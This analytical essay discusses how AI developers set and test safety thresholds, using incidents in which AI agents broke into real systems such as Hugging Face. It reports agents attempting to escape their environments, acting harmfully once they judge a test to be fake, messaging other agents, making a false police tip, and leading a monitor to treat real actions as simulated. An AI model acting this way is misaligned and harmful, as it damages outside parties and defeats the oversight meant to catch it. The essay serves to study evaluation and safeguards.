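Developers can fit a rule too closely to the latest incident. OpenAI based its new cut-off on the assumption that more capable models are the ones that need watching. That is reasonable for an attack that required unknown software flaws, but Anthropic's models entered real systems by basic means such as guessing weak passwords. The false police tip came from one of Anthropic's smaller models. Both companies warn that future incidents may not resemble past ones.

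They can also fit a rule to whichever tests they happen to have. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated security task with no permitted solution and a set of coding tasks that agents could finish only by probing or breaking out of their environment. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the first test and tried to break out in the second:

| Claude model | Harmful action, security task | Attempted escape, coding tasks |
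|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. If Anthropic restricted every model with a rate above 50 percent, only Mythos 5 would qualify on the security task, while the coding tasks would add Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Eight models are too few to show that the two behaviours are unrelated, and Anthropic advises against reading much into the exact order. But a company with only one of these tests could easily mistake that test's ranking for a general measure of danger. In separate research on automating alignment work, Anthropic notes that some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them.

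The remaining danger is that a company sets the threshold at a level its current models pass. Suppose there are five defensible ways to define and test a threshold, and a borderline model has a 30 percent chance of passing each, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one is 83 percent, so a company that chooses the definition after seeing the results can usually find a reason to release the model. This is the same problem as searching through many indicators for one that fits. No source shows that a company has deliberately chosen a definition this way, but Anthropic has changed the wording of one threshold while its models were approaching it.

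Anthropic's first report shows how easily a few cases can suggest a pattern. Of the three models involved, only the most recent stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. The company wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. It later reran the newest model from various points in the incident, and the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

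### The case for acting on a few incidents

A developer would also be wrong to ignore the incidents for fear of overfitting. A few events can refute the belief that the rate is negligible, even though they can't determine the exact rate. Suppose Anthropic had assumed a risk of one in a million per run. In 141,006 runs, the chance of three or more independent incidents would then have been about 1 in 2,400. But if all three had a single cause and count as one event, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one event, which is 13 percent and only weak evidence against the assumed rate.

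Lawyers at Lowenstein, an American firm, reached a similar view after the first two disclosures. They thought that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack went further on the blog Planned Obsolescence and called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last warning. Waiting for a larger sample is risky if the next incident could be much worse.

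Developers can also learn far more from each incident than economists can from a crisis. Anthropic could return a model to a point in its attack, change the evidence it saw and observe what it did. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when given clearer signs that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Such experiments help separate causes from coincidences, at least for the model and situation tested.

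Changes that address a known mechanism are therefore better supported. Disconnecting a test from the internet prevents this kind of incident whichever model is running, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a threshold. The level of capability at which monitoring should begin is much less certain.

### Pooling incidents and near misses

Companies could enlarge the sample by sharing their incidents, as economists do by pooling data from different countries. Including near misses would help even more because they are more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that one near miss in 30 turns into a breach, so that 90 near misses produce three breaches. The three breaches are compatible with expected numbers that differ by as much as a factor of 14, while the 90 near misses are compatible with an expected number between 72 and 111.

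OpenAI had such warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and another gained unintended internet access on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. If other developers had seen these warnings, they could have checked their own systems before July.

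An international aviation rule requires countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires near-miss reporting. They add that developers are often the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, but have the least incentive to report it.

Pooling banking crises works partly because economists outside the banks decide what counts as a crisis, whereas AI companies largely decide this for themselves. Even METR's investigators were limited to dates set by OpenAI, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first warnings in May. METR also says it was aware that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of its wording. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigators to be able to see complete transcripts, interview staff and run the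 models themselves.

Public databases also have problems with dates and duplicates. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is partly AI-generated and dated September 1, a month after Anthropic disclosed the incidents and several months after the first one occurred. Estimating a rate would also require companies to publish how many runs they had checked. More reports add little information if they all concern the same testing firm.

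### Keeping some tests unseen

Developers can hold back some tests while they train a model and choose its safeguards, then use them only for the final check. The recent incidents show why this matters for monitors. After the attack, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. It then reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that system includes the improvements, the result is in-sample, because the monitor was tested on the same attack used to improve it.

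Anthropic's checks included monitors it had not designed for these incidents. One, which blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, would have stopped two of the first three incidents. Another, meant mainly to detect sabotage, caught two but would probably have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but they falsely flag ordinary security tests so often that the company does not use them during such tests.

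Testing a safeguard on held-out incidents of the same kind has the same weakness as testing a crisis threshold on one held-out country during a global crisis. It shows only whether the safeguard works on another version of a known failure. Anthropic wrote 12 new scenarios to test for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence, and ran each five times. Those 60 runs may contain little more information than 12 independent cases, all of which concern a problem the company already knew about.

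Hold-outs are also less informative if models recognise them as tests. In Anthropic's simulations, newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, while a model it had trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. The error bar on that figure implies about 50 runs. If the other models had as many, zero attacks would put an upper bound of about 6 percent on each model's attack rate, even if the simulation were perfectly realistic.

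As in economics, a hold-out test becomes less reliable once developers have seen the result and changed the model. An outside organisation could keep the tests secret and reveal only whether a model passed, but a company could still learn from repeated attempts. The same reasoning would support limiting the number of attempts, though no source here proposes this.

### Writing commitments in advance

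A company can't adjust a rule to suit a particular model if it wrote the rule before it knew that model's results. Many early commitments were too vague to prevent such adjustments. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects criticisms that their thresholds were loosely defined, were open to different interpretations and lacked a clear procedure for updates. He also cites British government guidance that a threshold should rest on observations specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model has met it.

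OpenAI's 30-minute rule is closer to this standard. It sets a time limit and specifies what happens if the evidence is still unclear at the end. The company wrote it in response to one incident, but it also applies to later incidents, however different they are. An outsider with access to the records could check whether staff followed it.

The analogy with a preset crisis threshold fails because that threshold applies to an estimated probability, which can change with new conditions while the cut-off stays the same. An AI threshold usually describes particular abilities, so it can become outdated. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest public model when the company published its first framework in December 2023, and that later models showed dangerous capabilities the framework did not cover, such as scheming against their developers.

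A reasonable compromise would be to set a fixed procedure for revising thresholds. A company could announce and explain each change before testing the next model, and report the result under both the old and new wording for a year. Readers could then see whether a model passed only because the wording had changed. This proposal is an inference from the financial evidence, and none of the developers has adopted it in the documents discussed here.

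### Scoring old thresholds on new incidents

The nearest equivalent of recursive evaluation is to compare a company's thresholds and risk ratings from a past date with what happened later. By this standard, Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 produced a miss, because the company says they did not reveal misalignment of this severity.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which refers to secure systems and well-protected targets, is harder to score. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems without human direction, but the first model OpenAI rated Critical was a later one, Astra. One could count this as a missed warning, but OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a well-protected target, or that hundreds of cooperating agents achieved more than any one of them could alone. The definition doesn't settle whether this was a miss, so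 two people could score the threshold in opposite ways.

Ratings in words are even harder to check for overfitting. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When it gave the February rating, the company did not know that one of its break-ins had happened in January. The August report covered only the period to July 15, before the search that uncovered the incidents, so the higher rating may not reflect them.

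None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, so they can't show which rating was right. If "very low" meant 1 percent a year and "low" meant 10 percent, a year without a catastrophe would have a 99 percent chance under the first rating and 90 percent under the second. Companies would have to publish numerical forecasts of less serious events, such as the number of unauthorised entries into outside systems in the next six months, for anyone to check the forecasts' accuracy within a reasonable time.

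Even then, the scores would be imprecise for years. An evaluator would need about 20 independent incidents to distinguish reliably between an alarm that catches 80 percent of incidents and one that catches half. The models that caused the early incidents would probably be out of use before the last ones occurred.
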